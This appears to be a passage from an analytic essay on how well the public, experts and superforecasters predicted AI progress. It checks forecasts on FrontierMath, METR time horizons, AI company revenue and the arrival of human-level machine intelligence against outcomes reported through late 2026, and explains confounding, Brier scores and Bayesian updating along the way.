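| Study | What it compares | What people were asked | Date for advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | Randomly assigned forecasts | When AI will automate jobs, and worry about it | Only for job losses |
| Bryson Gillette | Tested and self-rated knowledge | Whether and when expert-level AI will arrive | Yes, but the knowledge groups are compared on whether it will arrive |
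| Fors Connolly and colleagues | Self-rated knowledge | When machines will do all jobs | Yes |
| Public First | Two years with different levels of ChatGPT use | When AI will be as smart as a human | Yes |
| Vicsek and Pinter | Students before and after generative AI spread | What they could imagine and what they expected | No |
| University of Delaware | Science fiction viewing | Support for developing AI | No |
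| Brewer and Cuddy | Science fiction viewing | Support for speculative technologies | No |
| *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* | Use of technology news | Descriptions of AI and attitudes to it | No |
| *Artists or art thieves?* | Different tweets | Attitudes to image generators | No |
| Colombatto and Fleming | Frequency of ChatGPT use | Whether ChatGPT is conscious | No |

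Even if a survey found that chatbot users expected AGI sooner than other people did, it would not show that chatbots were responsible, because users also differ in age, education and interest in technology. Age alone could create a difference. In 2024, Public First asked Britons to rate out of ten how likely it was that AI could do their job as well as they could within 20 years. The average was 5.2 among those aged 18 to 24 and 3.0 among those aged 65 and over. Younger people were also more likely to use chatbots.

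Suppose that half of adults are young and half are old, and that using a chatbot has no effect on anyone's expectations:

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect human-level AI before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults | 60% | 60% |
| Older adults | 20% | 40% |

Three-quarters of users are then young, so 55% of users expect human-level AI before 2040. Among non-users, who are mostly old, the figure is about 47%. A pollster would find an eight-point gap between users and non-users, even though using chatbots had not changed anyone's expectations.

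Adjusting for age would remove this gap but could leave others. People who already expect AGI soon have more reason to try a chatbot, and questions about age and education don't measure that interest. The effect of age can also vary between questions. In the American poll, 79% of people aged 55 and over thought that expert-level AI would be developed, compared with 72% of younger adults.

The effects of news coverage and chatbot use are just as hard to separate from each other. Columbia Journalism Review reports that online coverage of ChatGPT rose sharply in January and February 2023, as Microsoft and Google announced their own chatbots. Public First's first poll followed in March, so it can't show what Britons expected before either the coverage or the chatbots. On most of the sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, between half and three-quarters of AI articles published after ChatGPT's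 release mentioned it. The people most likely to try ChatGPT were probably also reading about it.

An experiment could test whether chatbot use changes when people expect AGI by giving randomly chosen non-users a chatbot for several months, then comparing their forecasts with those of non-users who weren't given one. A cheaper option would be to ask the same people about their forecasts, news habits and chatbot use every few months. LEAP already surveys the same members of the public repeatedly, so it could check whether people change their forecasts after they start using chatbots. This would show which change came first, though it wouldn't prove that one caused the other.

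## Whose expectations have held up better so far?

Experts have predicted recent AI progress more accurately than the public, but both groups greatly underestimated its speed. The long-range forecasts are harder to judge. In 2018, Americans as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, decades before the experts' date. HLMI hasn't arrived by the poll's definition, mainly because that definition includes physical work, but the public's date could still prove closer than the experts'.

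### Mathematics

LEAP's forecasts were most clearly wrong about FrontierMath, a test with problems like those a mathematics PhD student might spend several days solving. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was a score of 75% and the public's was 50%, but Todd reports that models had reached 94% by September 2026. Unless the test changes, both forecasts were too low, though the experts' was closer.

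The new score is also above 90%, the level at which Murphy and colleagues considered the test's first three tiers saturated. Fewer than a quarter of experts, and a far smaller share of the public, had expected a score that high by 2030.

The groups' forecasts were much closer to each other than to the outcome. Todd, a LEAP panelist, forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most. Panelists had read that the best score was 19%, so most of their forecasts probably fell between 19% and 32%. The actual score was more than 60 points above that range.

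LEAP also asked about the seven Millennium Prize Problems, of which mathematicians had solved only one. AI didn't have to solve one alone, because the question also counted substantial help. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, though a quarter of experts put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%. If the chance r is the same every year for 15 years, then:

(1 − r)¹⁵ = 0.40, so r is about 6%

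The median expert probably gave a smaller chance than that for the first few years, when AI would be less capable. But according to Todd, AI solved one of the seven problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. Formal validation could take several years, and LEAP may wait for it before resolving its question.

One early success wouldn't prove the experts wrong, since events with a 6% chance sometimes happen. But Todd reports that AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, so luck is a poor explanation. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

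AI researchers missed by more. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, apparently the ESPAI edition that AI Impacts was slow to publish. Their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, seven years later than the date researchers gave in 2023 for machines doing every task better than people, presumably including mathematics.

### The longest task AI can complete

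In spring 2026, LEAP's public group expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3 hours by the end of the year, and experts and superforecasters expected about half an hour more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast.

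The other two medians were almost certainly too low as well. Todd forecast six hours for the end of 2026 and still thought in October that this was on track. Progress may have been faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that task lengths on METR's original chart doubled every four months. At that rate, 3.1 hours in early May would become about 12 hours by the end of December, roughly four times what each group expected.

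The half-hour differences between the groups mean little, because the measurement is not that exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in human completion times as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so the Mythos figure could be anywhere from about 1 hour 20 minutes to 7 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is much better established than the exact horizon.

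Equal multiples of task length don't always represent equal progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. It found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so a small improvement could take a model's horizon from two minutes to 30. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. The increase from 1.5 to 3 hours that surprised LEAP's panel was in this harder range.

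Measurement has since become harder. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR was using in May. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update for METR, added much longer tasks. Earlier that month, METR (2026) had judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, so progress on such work had not stalled.

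### Who missed by the most

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress by more than AI experts had. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that the leaders' predictions for the next six months would take six to 18 months to come true would have done fairly well.

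Forecasters also underestimated progress outside mathematics. Todd predicted that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, which was well above the average forecast of any LEAP group. Models reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

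Todd gives two reasons for the errors, at least in Todd's own case. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought of scores in percentage points, although a rise from 10% to 20% is better seen as a doubling, like a rise from 2% to 4%. Both habits produce low forecasts when progress is speeding up. If progress had been slow, they would have helped, and the public's cautious forecasts might have been the most accurate.

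Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The review also covers only selected forecasts. But Todd counts several personal forecasts as failures and reports one that may prove too high, a median of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026.

One of the apparent underestimates may come from bad data. Most panelists expected AI to assist 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They had read that the share was 2%, but Murphy and colleagues later revised the figure for November 2024 to 4.1%. If the 5.7% was measured the same way, the share grew by about 40%, less than the doubling panelists had expected.

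Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. This matters for judging the public's forecasts, because LEAP's public group was especially doubtful about AI's effects on society.

A separate review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggests that people who followed AI closely did better over a single year. The review covered forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. Almost three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

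| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
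| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These enthusiasts expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, while most of LEAP's panelists, answering months later, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. But the enthusiasts underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern about technology. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high" in 2025, which it did.

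Even a forecaster with a good record can soon underestimate progress. Ajeya Cotra, whose AGI forecast moved ten years closer in 2022, came third in that survey. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at 50% success would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, the estimate had already risen from about five hours to about 12, though the new figure was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative.

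Some people expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, described AI taking over its own development and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised their estimate to about 75% in July. Revenue, however, grew faster than in the scenario. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's count.

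### Did HLMI arrive by 2026?

In its 2018 poll, GovAI asked about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. It made no exception for physical work, so cooking, plumbing and nursing all counted.

The median human is quite a low standard for office work. That person can't write software or draft a contract, so a machine can do both better and still be worse than a professional. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. That is evidence against AGI as LEAP defines it, which has to outdo a very good professional, but not against HLMI, because the median human would presumably fail too. Today's models may already meet the 2018 definition for much office work.

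Physical work is harder for machines because the median human is good at it. Most adults can clear a table, make a bed or help someone up the stairs, and HLMI would have to do almost all such tasks better. Metaculus users did not expect even a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Physical tasks make up too much of the economy to be the exceptions that "almost all" allows, so HLMI as defined in 2018 does not exist in December 2026.

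That doesn't make the public's forecast wrong, since a 50% chance of arrival is also a 50% chance of no arrival. One way to judge a probability is the Brier score, its squared distance from the outcome:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The table compares the public's forecast with the 10% chance of HLMI within nine years that researchers gave in 2016. The last column shows what the scores would be if only desk work counted and today's models were good enough at it.

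| Forecast | Score if HLMI has not arrived | Score if desk work alone were enough |
|---|---|---|
| Public: 50% by 2026 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Researchers: 10% by 2025 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The researchers did clearly better than the public under the actual definition, but would have done clearly worse under the looser one. They were also asked about a more capable machine, which slightly favors them in this comparison. The public scores 0.25 under either definition, the same as anyone would get by answering 50% to every question.

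The public's date of 2026 may end up closer than the researchers' 2061, and it will if HLMI arrives before the middle of 2043, halfway between the two. Metaculus users expect AGI before then, in 2030, while AI researchers' most recent published date for HLMI, again a more capable machine, is later, in 2047.

Other early forecasts are even harder to score. In 2023, Americans' median forecast was that AGI would arrive in two years, but without a definition of AGI, nobody can say whether it had arrived by 2025.

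### Why near-term accuracy is weak evidence about AGI

People who forecast next year's test scores well are not necessarily good at forecasting AGI. In the survey for 2025, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores than the others, but Epoch AI found the two groups about equally accurate. Those with later HLMI dates did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

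Bayes' rule shows what this implies:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this record if AGI is near ÷ chance of this record if AGI is far off)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI is near, which is odds of 1 to 3. If the past year's results were twice as likely in a world where AGI is near as in one where it is not, the odds become 2 to 3, or a 40% chance. If the results were equally likely either way, the chance stays at 25%, however impressive they are.

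People can also agree about the results but disagree about what they imply. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think test scores reveal about progress towards HLMI. A forecaster who shares Erdil's view could have predicted every score in 2026 correctly without changing when they expect AGI.

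The number of successful forecasts can also be misleading, because several successes may reflect little more than one good guess. Scores in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity tend to rise together when models improve, so someone who correctly guessed that the faster trend would continue could be right about all three.

There is good reason to doubt that test scores carry over to ordinary work. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to them, and experienced staff are faster. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and less definite goals. METR's November update included some tasks with less definite goals, such as designing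 new tests of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is enormous. It compares data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with an estimate that the best models had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a different index of AI ability, and is far above the six hours Todd expected by the end of the year. But even six hours would be 30 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the internal tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses.

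Because test scores are only weakly linked to AGI, LEAP's public group could be right to doubt AI's place in society even though it badly underestimated AI's scores on FrontierMath. The experts made smaller errors, but their AGI date of around 2050 could still be wrong. Nearly everyone underestimated progress on the tests, though, which is some reason to think that AGI dates based on slower progress are too late.

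An early guess can also turn out to be right for poor reasons. If HLMI arrived in 2028, the Americans who in 2018 gave it a 54% chance would look far-sighted, even though many may have chosen a number near the middle of the scale. Their answers would deserve more credit if they had also predicted steps along the way, such as when AI would write working software or solve open mathematics problems.

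A wrong forecast can also be useful if it comes with reasons. Todd expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having truly new ideas, and partly for that reason gave AI little chance of solving a Millennium problem. The gap was smaller than Todd had thought, so anyone who relied on the same argument for a late AGI date now has a specific reason to reconsider it.
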